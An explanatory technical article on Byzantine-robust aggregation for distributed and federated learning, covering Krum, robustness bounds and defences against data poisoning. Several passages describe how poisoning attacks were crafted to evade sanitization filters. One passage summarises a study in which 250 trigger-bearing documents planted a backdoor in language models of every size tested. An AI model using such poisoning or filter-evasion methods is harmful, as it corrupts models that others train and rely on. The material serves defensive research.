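# Byzantine-robust aggregation in distributed and federated learning, and what it requires of the trainer's access to data

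## Distributed training and what the server can see

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send back false results. Usually, each computer, or worker, uses its own data to calculate how the model should change and sends this update to a central server. The server combines the updates into a single change, applies it, and sends the new model back to the workers. Most systems average the updates, but one bad worker is enough to ruin an average. Robust methods replace the average with a function that a minority of workers cannot control. These methods need no access to anyone's training data, so they suit cases where the data belong to hospitals, banks or phone owners.

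### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The gradient of the loss is a vector of d numbers that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it at every step from a random sample of examples. The distributed version divides this work among several machines.

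Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out one round as follows. The server broadcasts the current parameters x to n workers. Each honest worker draws a sample of data, computes the gradient of the loss at x on that sample, and sends back the result, Vᵢ. The server then applies a function F to everything it has received and takes a step:

new x = x − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

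Here γ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and F is usually the average. The rounds are synchronous. If a worker sends nothing, the server treats its vector as zero.

In federated averaging, a worker does more computation before it reports to the server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) designed the method for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and coined the term "federated learning". Workers in this setting are usually called clients. On phones, communication limits training more than computation does. The researchers expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and expected owners to let a phone take part only while it was charging and on unmetered wi-fi. So in each round the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data, perhaps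 for several passes, and returns the resulting model. The server averages the returned models, weighting each in proportion to its client's number of training examples.

If each client takes only one step, using all its data, federated averaging is equivalent to distributed gradient descent, because averaging the models after one step gives the same result as averaging the gradients and then stepping. With more steps, the two methods are no longer equivalent, and the average of several neural networks is not guaranteed to be a good network. McMahan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Averaging two networks that had started from different random parameters produced a bad network, but averaging two that had started from the same parameters produced one with a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either original. Federated averaging starts all clients from the same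 model in every round, as in the second test. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronised stochastic gradient descent.

In federated averaging, the update is the difference between the model a client received and the model it returned. In both schemes, the server receives n vectors of length d and has to combine them into one. Federated averaging weights each client's update by its number of examples, and a server that never sees the data has to rely on the count each client reports.

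### Where the data lie

How much else the server can observe depends on who holds the data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these three typical settings.

| | Datacentre | A few organisations ("cross-silo") | Many devices ("cross-device") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Location of the data | One central store, which any worker can read | Each organisation keeps its own | Each device keeps its own |
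| Can the trainer move data between workers? | Yes, freely | No | No |
| Can the server contact a particular worker? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the same worker come back in later rounds? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

In a datacentre, the trainer distributes the work only for speed. The trainer owns the examples and the machines, and can shuffle the data so that every worker holds a fair sample. Proposed uses of cross-silo federated learning include risk prediction for reinsurance, drug discovery and the mining of health records, where law or confidentiality stops the parties from pooling their data.

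The phone setting is the most restrictive. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical application draws on a million to ten billion devices, selects 50 to 5,000 for each round, and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5% of the selected devices can be expected to drop out during a round because the battery runs low or the connection fails. A given phone will probably take part only once, so the server cannot build up a record of how it behaves. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that averaging does not require the server to know where an update came from, so clients could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor.

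Google uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it in its QuickType keyboard. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) lists production systems at Google, Apple and Meta and reports that federated learning can scale to millions of devices.

### Byzantine workers

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything. The cause may be malice, but González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing robust methods, also count hardware faults, software faults and corrupted local data. The theory treats all of these alike and assumes the worst case. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, the Byzantine workers know the function F and what every other worker has sent, and they can coordinate. Few real attackers would know so much, but a guarantee that holds against these workers also holds against weaker ones and against accidents. The server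 is assumed to be honest and reliable.

The name comes from an allegory in "The Byzantine Generals Problem", published in 1982 by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. Several generals around a city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, while traitors among them send one vote to some colleagues and the opposite vote to others. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors. Training with a central server is easier in one respect, since all workers report to a single honest party and cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients. But workers send vectors that may have billions of entries, which makes the problem harder than a vote between two options, and even honest workers send different vectors because each has looked at different examples.

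Distributed systems usually tolerate faulty machines by having several machines carry out the same steps and stay in agreement. Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways of applying this to training and rejected both. If all workers compute on the same sample, every machine has to receive those data and repeat the heavy computation, which defeats the purpose of distributing the work. If the workers only vote on a proposed update, they cannot check that it was computed from real data. The remaining option is to let each worker send its own vector and to choose F more carefully.

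### Why the average fails

Suppose seven workers each send a single number, so that d = 1. Five are honest and send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.35, which are estimates of the same gradient from different samples. Their mean is 1.0. The other two are Byzantine and send −20 each. The total is 5 − 40 = −35, and the average is −5. The server therefore moves the model five times as far as the honest workers' mean would have moved it, and in the opposite direction.

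An attacker can be far more precise than this. Suppose that one worker knows what the other n − 1 have sent. Call the sum of their updates T, and let U be any value that the attacker would like the average to take. It sends

nU − T

The total over all workers is then T + nU − T = nU, so the average is exactly U. In the example, if one of the two Byzantine workers sends a harmless 1.0, the six updates other than the attacker's add up to 6. The attacker can bring the average back to −5 on its own by sending −41, or it can send −6, which makes the average 0 and stops the model from changing. With longer vectors, the attacker does the same calculation for each coordinate.

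Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every fixed weighted sum with nonzero weights, so the weights of federated averaging offer no protection. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would solve the problem, but the server would have to know which worker is the attacker. As González and colleagues note, averaging is also the standard step in later federated algorithms such as FedProx and FedYogi, which share the weakness. An attacker that does not know the other updates cannot set the average to a chosen U, but it can still push the average as far away as it likes by sending a large enough vector.

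### What a robust rule has to achieve

An aggregation rule is the function F that turns the n updates of a round into one. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim of training as a model at which the average loss of the honest workers has (nearly) zero gradient, leaving out the Byzantine workers' data. The ideal output in each round is therefore the mean of the honest updates. No rule can always return this mean, because the server does not know which workers are honest, so the paper's definition of robustness allows an error proportional to the spread of the honest updates.

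Formally, a rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and for every group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the mean of the group and |S| its size. The left side is the squared distance from the output to the group's mean, and the right side is κ times the group's variance. The condition covers every group of that size because any of them might be the honest one.

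In the seven-worker example, the honest group has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.045. The plain average of all seven values is −5, so its squared distance from the honest mean is 36, which is 800 times the variance. If the two Byzantine workers send −200 instead of −20, the ratio rises to about 73,000. The ratio has no upper limit, so the plain average is not (2, κ)-robust for any κ.

Blanchard and colleagues had earlier set a looser condition, that the rule's expected output point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient and that its random variation stay bounded. The 2023 definition replaced this with a distance, which makes rules easier to compare, but it did not fix a single κ, since a rule that is robust with κ = 3 is also robust with κ = 10. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) use the smallest κ that works for a given rule, which they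 write κ*. A published κ is then an upper bound on κ*, and they find that several earlier bounds believed to be tight are loose.

The coefficient matters because it affects how good the finished model is guaranteed to be. When the honest workers compute exact gradients of smooth loss functions, Allouah and colleagues bound the squared gradient at the end of training by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The second is proportional to κ and to the differences between the honest workers' gradients, and further training does not remove it.

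The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the smallest fraction of Byzantine workers at which its error can no longer be bounded. A single Byzantine worker can make the average's error unbounded, however many other workers there are. No rule that uses only the updates can have a breakdown point above one half. Suppose half of the workers send 0 and the other half send 1,000. The server receives the same numbers whichever half is honest, so its output is the same in both cases and must be wrong by at least 500 in one of them. Replacing 1,000 with larger numbers can make this error arbitrarily large, while the variance among the honest workers stays at zero, so no multiple of that variance can bound the error.

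Below one half a bound is possible, but there is a floor under it. Allouah and colleagues derive the floor by grouping the same inputs in two ways. Let five of seven workers send 0 and two send 1. The five zeros may be the honest group; they have no variance, so a robust rule has to return 0. But the honest group may just as well consist of three of the zeros and the two ones, with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. Measured against that group, the output 0 has a squared error of 0.16, which is two thirds of the variance, and κ cannot be smaller than 2/3. The same argument for general n and f gives

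κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

With 100 workers, the floor is 0.125 for 10 Byzantine workers, 2 for 40, and 24.5 for 49. In the earlier example of seven numbers, a rule with κ = 2/3 must return a value between about 0.83 and 1.17, whatever the two Byzantine workers send.

### What the trainer may have access to

All of this assumes a server that receives n separate vectors and has no other information. Real trainers may have more or less than that, and the choice of defence depends on which of the following they have.

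- The training examples. A trainer who holds them can inspect, filter or relabel them before or during training. This is the normal situation in a datacentre.
- Each worker's separate update. The server can compare the vectors with one another, measure the distances between them and discard some. The definition of (f, κ)-robustness presupposes this much.
- A trusted dataset, meaning a small set of examples that the server holds and knows to be clean. From these it can compute a gradient of its own to set beside the ones it receives.
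- The assignment of data to workers. A trainer who decides which worker processes which examples can give the same examples to several workers and compare their answers.
- Control of the workers' code. In a federated round the server sends each client a training program along with the model, but the owner of the device may run something else. A trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running, is one way to close that gap. In Meta's Papaya system the devices compute the gradients and such environments on the server only combine them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a production deployment in which they run the training code on the server as well.
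- Only the sum of the updates. A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation can hide the individual vectors from the server. The reason for hiding them is that an update can give its sender away: McMahan and colleagues describe a simple model over word counts, in which the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words the user has typed.

### The usual assumptions

Proofs of robustness commonly assume a bound on f, the number of Byzantine workers. Many rules take this bound as a setting that the operator has to fix before training starts, and the guarantee covers up to that many Byzantine workers. The proofs also commonly assume an honest majority, f < n/2, which the argument about the two halves shows is unavoidable for a server that has only the updates. Some proofs require a slightly stronger condition, such as 2f + 2 < n in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues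 for Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours.

An honest worker estimates the gradient from a sample, so its update differs from the true gradient by chance. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient, and that their expected squared distance from that gradient is dσ², where σ measures the noise per coordinate. A worker can reduce the noise by using more examples, since a batch of b examples divides σ by the square root of b.

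The remaining assumption is that honest workers hold similar data. Differences between their data, called heterogeneity, are separate from noise and persist even if every worker computes its gradient over all its data. Allouah and colleagues bound these differences with a number G. At every setting of the parameters, the honest workers' true gradients lie, in mean square, no further than G from their average. If all honest workers have the same loss function, G is zero. A datacentre can come close to this by shuffling data among its workers, but a phone holds one person's messages and photographs, which may not resemble those of the population. The breakdown point also depends on the form of the assumption. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses a weaker condition that lets the differences grow with the size of the gradient, and under it the breakdown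 point falls below one half.

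## Defences that examine the training examples

A Byzantine worker can send any update. Data poisoning is a more limited attack, since the attacker corrupts the training examples but not the computation. It can also be much easier to carry out. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that when a system learns from its users, an attacker may only have to open a user account. Some attackers want to lower the model's overall accuracy. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave on inputs that contain a chosen trigger, such as a phrase or a small mark in an image, while it stays accurate on other inputs. A trainer who holds all the examples has several defences against both, but each depends on data or control that a federated server usually lacks.

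### Removing outliers

Data sanitization means deleting suspicious examples and training on the rest. The reasoning is that poisoned examples that look just like clean data would hardly change the model, so harmful ones should stand out.

Steinhardt and colleagues studied two filters for problems with two classes. The sphere filter discards every example that lies too far from the centroid of its class, which is the mean of the class's examples. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line through the two centroids, because the classes differ in that direction. The trainer sets the cut-off distances, for example so that the filters remove 30% of the data.

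Trying a filter against known attacks leaves open whether a cleverer attack would get through. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for a bound that covers every possible attack. Suppose the attacker adds ε poisoned examples for each clean one. For any model θ, define

B(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε · (largest loss under θ of any example that passes the filter)

Training selects the model with the lowest total loss on the examples it receives, so the selected model's total loss is no higher than that of θ, which training could also have selected. That total divided by the number of clean examples is at most B(θ), whatever the attacker adds. Losses are never negative, so the selected model's average loss on the clean examples is also at most B(θ). For example, if ε = 0.3 and some model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on every example that passes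 the filter, the trained model's average clean loss is at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09.

An algorithm searches for the θ with the lowest bound. At each step it finds the worst example that would pass the filter and adjusts the model in response. Together, these examples form a real attack, so the trainer can compare the damage it does with the bound.

The certificate is approximate because it assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean examples that matter. The loss function also has to be convex, which is true for linear classifiers such as support vector machines but generally not for neural networks. Calculating the certificate requires the clean data, which a trainer under attack does not have separately from the poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the certificate for assessing a defence at the design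 stage.

They first gave the filters the true centroids, which no real trainer would know. On images of the digits 1 and 7 and on photographs of dogs and fish, none of the attacks they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with ε = 0.3. The certified limits were 7% and 10% respectively. Film reviews from IMDB were much easier to attack, and 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is favourable, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful example that stays within the permitted distances.

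A real trainer has to estimate the centroids from data that already contain the poison. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets. With 30%, their attack raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. The poisoned examples shifted a centroid, which turned the slab, so examples far outside the original limits passed the filter.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, later designed attacks against five filters at once. Besides the sphere and slab filters, these included one that removes examples with a high loss, one that removes examples outside the few directions in which most of the data vary, and one that removes examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. An attacker can easily evade the neighbour filter by placing five near-copies beside a poisoned example, so that it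 is no longer isolated. To evade the loss filter, the attacker chooses a bad model as a decoy and then looks for poisoned examples that the decoy fits well. Training on these examples moves the learned model towards the decoy, so they end up with a low loss.

Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade data filters. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error of a spam classifier trained on Enron's e-mails from 3% to 24%, and the error on the IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks, which were not designed to evade the filters, all failed. The tests somewhat favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. They also covered only automatic filters. A person might have found the poisoned e-mails odd, but a trainer with more data than anyone can read has to rely on automatic filters.

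### Looking inside the network

A backdoor leaves the model accurate on ordinary inputs, so an accuracy test will not reveal it, but the values inside the network may. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of cars with a small yellow square in one corner to the training set and labels them "bird". The trained network gives these cars the same label as real birds, but the yellow square activates different neurons from those that feathers and beaks activate.

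Activation clustering uses this difference. The trainer trains a network on all the data, including any poison, then runs every example labelled "bird" through it and records the values in the last layer before the output. A standard clustering algorithm splits these records into two groups. If one group is small and clearly separate, the trainer inspects its examples, removes or relabels the bad ones, and trains again. Inspection matters because a clean class can also split, for instance into birds in flight and birds on water. SEVER, a related method, applies a statistical test to the gradients of individual examples.

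Pruning removes neurons from the trained network and leaves the training data unchanged. Kairouz and colleagues' survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* traces the method to experiments in which backdoored inputs often activated neurons that clean inputs did not. The trainer runs a set of clean examples through the network, measures each neuron's average activity, and removes the least active ones until accuracy on the clean set starts to fall. If the backdoor depends on neurons that clean inputs don't activate, pruning removes it too. The trainer can then train the network briefly on clean data to recover lost accuracy. An attacker who expects pruning can try to build the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use, so that removing them would reduce accuracy.

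### Voting among models trained on separate data

Unlike the methods above, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does not have to tell what is poisoned from what is clean. It divides the training data into k parts, trains one model on each part, and has the k models vote on the label of every new input. Each example is assigned to a part by a hash function, which is a fixed calculation on the example's own content. For images, the function adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k. An attacker who inserts an example therefore changes only one part and cannot move any other example to a different part.

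Suppose 220 models vote on an image, 160 for one label and 60 for another. An inserted example can corrupt at most one model, and the worst it can do is move that model's vote from the leading label to the runner-up. This reduces the lead of 100 by two. After 49 insertions the count is at worst 111 to 109, and after 50 it is 110 to 110. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label with the lower class number. If the leading label has the lower number, it survives 50 insertions; otherwise it survives 49. With v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, the number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the result is

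⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 0 if the leader wins a tie and 1 if it does not, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts twice, as a deletion followed by an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. A tolerance of 50 therefore covers 25 altered examples. The proof also requires that the same part always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed before training.

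The guarantee cannot exceed k/2, so the trainer wants many parts, but more parts leave less data for each model. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, 1,200 parts gave an accuracy of 95.85% without an attack, and for at least half of the test images, the prediction was guaranteed to tolerate 448 insertions or deletions. With 3,000 parts, each model learned from about 20 images and was right only half the time. The vote was still right on 93.36% of test images, and the median tolerance rose to 509. CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, is harder to learn from so few examples. With 50 parts, the accuracy was 70% and the median tolerance was 9. With 250 parts, the accuracy fell to 56% and the median tolerance to 5, because the weaker models disagreed more often.

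*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this trade-off is hard to avoid. It conjectures, roughly, that if a learner needs s clean examples to predict an input correctly, then a training set of N examples can tolerate at most a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/s. If this is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

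A trainer who trusts the images and doubts only the labels can do better. Levine and Feizi let every model learn general features from all the images, without labels, but gave each model only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89%, and the predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 false labels.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

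These tolerances are useful only if they exceed the number of examples that an attacker can plant. For large language models, which learn from text collected on the public web, researchers had usually measured this number as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the absolute number matters more. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments). The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

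The backdoor attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. When Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor in a partly trained model and then continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor weakened slowly.

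A company that trains such a model holds every document and controls every step of training, so its defences can have full access. But even if a filter that discarded 1% of the tokens caught all the poison, it would discard about 6,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one. Random tokens may be fairly easy to recognise, but an attacker with a different aim could use text that reads normally. The experiment measured how much poison a backdoor needs, not how well a filter could find it.

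With partition voting, the trainer would need at least 500 models to guarantee that 250 inserted documents could not change an answer. Each model would receive about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train only a 26-million-parameter model. The guarantee rests on the pessimistic assumption that one document can corrupt a whole model, whereas 100 were too few in the experiment. Fewer models might be enough in practice, but the trainer would lose the guarantee. Voting is also harder to apply to language models, because they produce free text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels.

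### When the clients keep their data

The four defences need different things from the trainer.

| Defence | Data needed | Control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal | Every example, with its label | Delete examples before training |
| Activation clustering | Every example, with its label | Read the network's internal values, delete examples, train again |
| Pruning | Clean examples that resemble the training data | Change the finished network |
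| Partition voting | Every example, but only to assign it to a part | Train many models on chosen parts |

Kairouz and colleagues argue that neither sanitization nor pruning works directly in federated learning, because both generally need the clients' data or similar data. They leave open whether researchers can adapt either method without reducing privacy. Three obstacles make this difficult, and solving one may not solve the others.

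The examples are out of the server's sight. It cannot calculate a centroid from them or run them through the network. Pruning suffers least, since the server holds the model and can remove neurons from it, but it needs clean examples that represent all the clients. For a phone keyboard, that means text resembling its users' private messages. (A server that does have a small trusted dataset can also use it to score the updates.)

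A malicious client can ignore an instruction to clean its data. The server may build a filter into the training program, but the owner of the device can remove it. The owner can also skip training and send whatever update the poisoned data would have produced. As Kairouz and colleagues observe, data poisoning is a special case of poisoning the update. A filter on the device therefore protects against poisoned data that reaches an honest client from outside, such as spam in the user's inbox, but not against a client that the attacker controls.

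A federated server cannot choose subsets of the training examples and retrain on them. Activation clustering ends with a second round of training without the suspect examples, and partition voting needs the examples split into k separate parts. The server chooses clients, not examples, and a phone that took part once may never return. Clients could sort their own examples by hash value, but a malicious client could still contribute to every part. A guarantee that tolerates 50 poisoned examples may also fail against a single malicious client. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) point out in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* that such a client can poison as many of its own examples as it likes, so a guarantee counted in examples loses its meaning in federated learning.

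### Cleaning by the clients

Clients can see their own examples, so they could clean the data themselves. This is most plausible when a few organisations train together. A hospital can authenticate itself to the server, sign an agreement and check its records before training starts. Kairouz and colleagues think organisations may clean their data this way but phones are unlikely to. Authentication identifies the sender of an update and may deter a hospital with a reputation to lose from cheating, but it does not verify that the sender cleaned its data.

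For stronger assurance, Kairouz and colleagues suggest exploring zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a client prove that its update has some agreed property without revealing the data. They also mention hardware attestation, with which a phone might certify that it computed an update correctly from pictures taken by its own camera. This would prevent the owner from inventing an update or using doctored files, but the owner could photograph a misleading scene, so a filter for bad examples would still be useful.

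Such a filter also needs a centroid to compare the examples with. If each client computes the centroid from only its own data, it reflects the habits of one person or one hospital, and if most of that client's data are poisoned, the filter will treat the poisoned examples as normal. A centroid for the whole population would need contributions from all clients, including the malicious ones. Poisoned centroids defeated the sphere and slab filters on the digits.

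### Voting among groups of clients

Partition voting adapts better to federated learning because the server can choose which clients train together, even if it cannot choose their examples. Cao, Jia and Gong draw many random groups of s clients from a total of n, train a separate model with each group by ordinary federated learning, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A malicious client can change its data and updates in any way, but it affects only the models of the groups it belongs to.

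Let q be the share of all possible groups that contain no malicious client. With f malicious clients,

q = C(n − f, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s clients from n. In the worst case, every model from a contaminated group switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. If p₁ and p₂ are their shares of the vote without an attack, the leader is safe as long as

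p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − q)

With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of 10, q is about 0.82. The leading label then needs a margin of about 37 percentage points.

Training a model for every possible group is impractical, since even 100 clients form about 17 trillion groups of 10. Cao and colleagues trained models for 500 randomly chosen groups on MNIST and estimated the vote shares from those, which leaves a small, adjustable probability that a certificate is wrong. With 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, the certified accuracy was 88%, meaning that 88% of the test images received the right label and would keep it whatever the 20 clients did. Certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious clients. A single model trained by federated averaging has a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious client.

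Random groups overlap. In this experiment each client belonged to five groups on average, so 20 malicious clients would contaminate about 90 of the 500. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removed the overlap by assigning each client to one group according to a hash of its user ID, which the client cannot change after registration. Levine and Feizi's formula then applies with clients in place of examples. A vote of 160 to 60 tolerates 50 malicious clients, or 49 if the leader would lose a tie, however many examples each poisons. With 500 groups of about two clients each, the certified accuracy on MNIST was 81% when 100 of the 1,000 clients were malicious.

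Each client in this scheme trains only one model, and Cao and colleagues show that it need not do more work or send more data than in ordinary federated learning. But the server has to store all the models and run each of them for every prediction. Each model also learns from very few clients, which is enough for handwritten digits but may not be for harder tasks. The number of participants also limits the guarantee. Ten hospitals split into five groups can tolerate at most two malicious members, and only when all five models agree. Networks of phones have more participants, but an attacker can use one powerful computer to simulate many fake phones and register each as a client.

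The voting guarantee covers the label that a particular input receives. Robust aggregation rules limit how far malicious clients can move the model's parameters, but Cao and colleagues stress that this does not ensure that any given prediction stays the same. However, a robust rule produces one model from all the clients' data. A trainer can combine the two approaches by using a robust rule to merge the updates within each group. In their experiments, Cao and colleagues used plain averaging by default and also tried Krum, the trimmed mean and the median.

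## Krum: choosing the update closest to its neighbours

A server that cannot see the workers' training examples can still compare the updates they send. Honest workers with similar data estimate the same gradient, so their updates should lie close together, and an update with few others near it is suspect. Blanchard and colleagues applied this idea in Krum, an aggregation rule they proposed in 2017 to replace averaging. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.

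### How the rule works

The server gives each update a score. It computes the squared distance from that update to every other one, keeps the n − f − 2 smallest distances and adds them up:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ nearest to Vᵢ

Krum outputs the update with the lowest score and discards the others. The table shows the scores for the earlier example of seven workers, two of them Byzantine. With f = 2, each score covers three neighbours.

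| Update | Squared distances to its three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.1225 | 0.2525 |
| 0.9 | 0.01, 0.0225, 0.04 | 0.0725 |
| 1.0 | 0.0025, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.1025 |
| 1.05 | 0.0025, 0.0225, 0.09 | 0.115 |
| 1.35 | 0.09, 0.1225, 0.2025 | 0.415 |
| −20 (each of two) | 0, 428.49, 436.81 | 865.30 |

Krum returns 0.9, close to the honest mean of 1.0, whereas the plain average was −5. The two Byzantine workers are at distance zero from each other, but each score is based on three neighbours, so at least two of each one's neighbours must be honest. If the Byzantine workers sent −200 instead, their scores would only rise.

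Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding Byzantine workers can defeat a simpler rule, which selects the update with the lowest total distance to all the others. That update is always the one nearest to the average, so one attacker can shift the average and the other can send exactly the shifted value. In the example, if the first sends −125 and the second sends −20, the average of the seven values is −20, and the simpler rule selects it. Krum does not, because it scores −20 only against its nearest neighbours, which do not include −125, and that score is over 1,300.

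Another option is to examine every possible group of n − f updates and use the most compact one. Blanchard and colleagues consider this more robust, but the number of groups grows exponentially, so examining them all takes too much computation.

Krum limits the error but does not remove it. If the two Byzantine workers send 1.3 each instead of −20, their scores fall to 0.065 and Krum selects their value. The squared error is then 0.09, twice the variance of the honest updates. An attacker does the most damage by sending values that lie among the honest ones, and attacks that do this round after round are a serious problem for Krum.

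### What Blanchard and colleagues prove

They call the property they want (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let g be the true gradient, E F the expected output of the rule, and α an angle of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees. Whatever the f Byzantine workers send, the output has to satisfy

⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

The left side is the inner product of the two vectors, which is positive when they point less than 90 degrees apart. A small step against the expected output therefore lowers the loss. The definition also limits the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length in terms of the moments of honest updates. Without that limit, rare, enormous outputs could disrupt training even if the output pointed the right way on average.

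To prove the inequality, it is enough to show that the expected output lies within a distance r < ‖g‖ of g. The inner product is then at least ‖g‖² − r‖g‖, which is the required bound with sin α = r/‖g‖.

The hard part is to bound r when Krum selects a Byzantine update, since that update can be anything. But its score is no higher than any honest update's. An honest update's score leaves out the f + 1 updates farthest from it. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and any Byzantine update that counts towards the score is no farther away than that honest one. Distances between honest updates therefore limit every honest score, and so the Byzantine winner's score too. At least n − 2f − 2 of the winner's neighbours are honest, and a low score means it must lie near them.

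The final bound contains only distances between honest updates. With noise of σ per coordinate, two honest updates have an expected squared distance of 2dσ², which leads to

r = η · √d · σ, where η² = 2 · ( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) )

The factor η grows like √n when f is fixed and like n when f is a fixed share of the workers. For 100 workers, it is about 21 with f = 10 and 104 with f = 40. These values may be higher than necessary. The formula gives 14 even with f = 0, and Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a better proof could lower the factor.

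### The conditions behind the proof

The number of workers must exceed 2f + 2, so that the winner is certain to have an honest neighbour. With three Byzantine workers among seven, each score would cover only two neighbours. If all three sent −20, each of them would score zero and one would win. With 100 workers, the condition allows up to 48 to be Byzantine.

The proof also requires the honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution with mean g. Phones do not meet this condition, and an honest phone with unusual data may look just like an attacker. Krum also selects a single update, so each round's step reflects only one owner's data. In federated averaging, a client that trains for several steps does not return an estimate of the gradient at the starting point. The server can still run Krum on such updates, but the proof does not cover them.

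Finally, the noise must be small compared with the gradient:

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

For large models, this condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose there are 100 workers with f = 10, the gradient has length 1, and the noise per coordinate is 0.001. With d = 100 parameters, the left side is 20.8 × 10 × 0.001, or about 0.21, so the condition holds. The left side rises to 2.1 with 10,000 parameters and 20.8 with a million, so the condition fails in both cases even though the noise per coordinate is the same.

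Larger batches help because b times as many examples divide σ by √b. To bring 20.8 below 1, each worker in the million-parameter model would need about 431 times as many examples per round. With a billion parameters it would need about 431,000 times as many, since the required batch grows in proportion to d. (The calculation keeps the length of the gradient fixed. If a larger model also had a gradient longer by a factor of √d, the condition would be no harder to meet.)

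Training also makes the condition harder to meet. As the model approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise need not. In the example with 100 parameters, the guarantee ends once the gradient's length falls below about 0.21. Blanchard and colleagues therefore claim only that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", meaning that the gradient's length is at most η√dσ. Inside that region, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias which update Krum chooses. The convergence proof also assumes that the loss is smooth, that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and that far from the origin the gradient points roughly away from it, which stops the parameters from drifting off without limit.

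### Multi-Krum and the cost of comparing updates

Krum takes time of order n²d for n workers and d parameters, because the server measures the distance between every pair of updates. With 100 workers there are 4,950 pairs, while averaging needs only one pass over the 100 vectors. Krum's time grows only linearly with d, whereas older methods for reaching approximate agreement on vectors take time of order nᵈ, which rules them out for neural networks.

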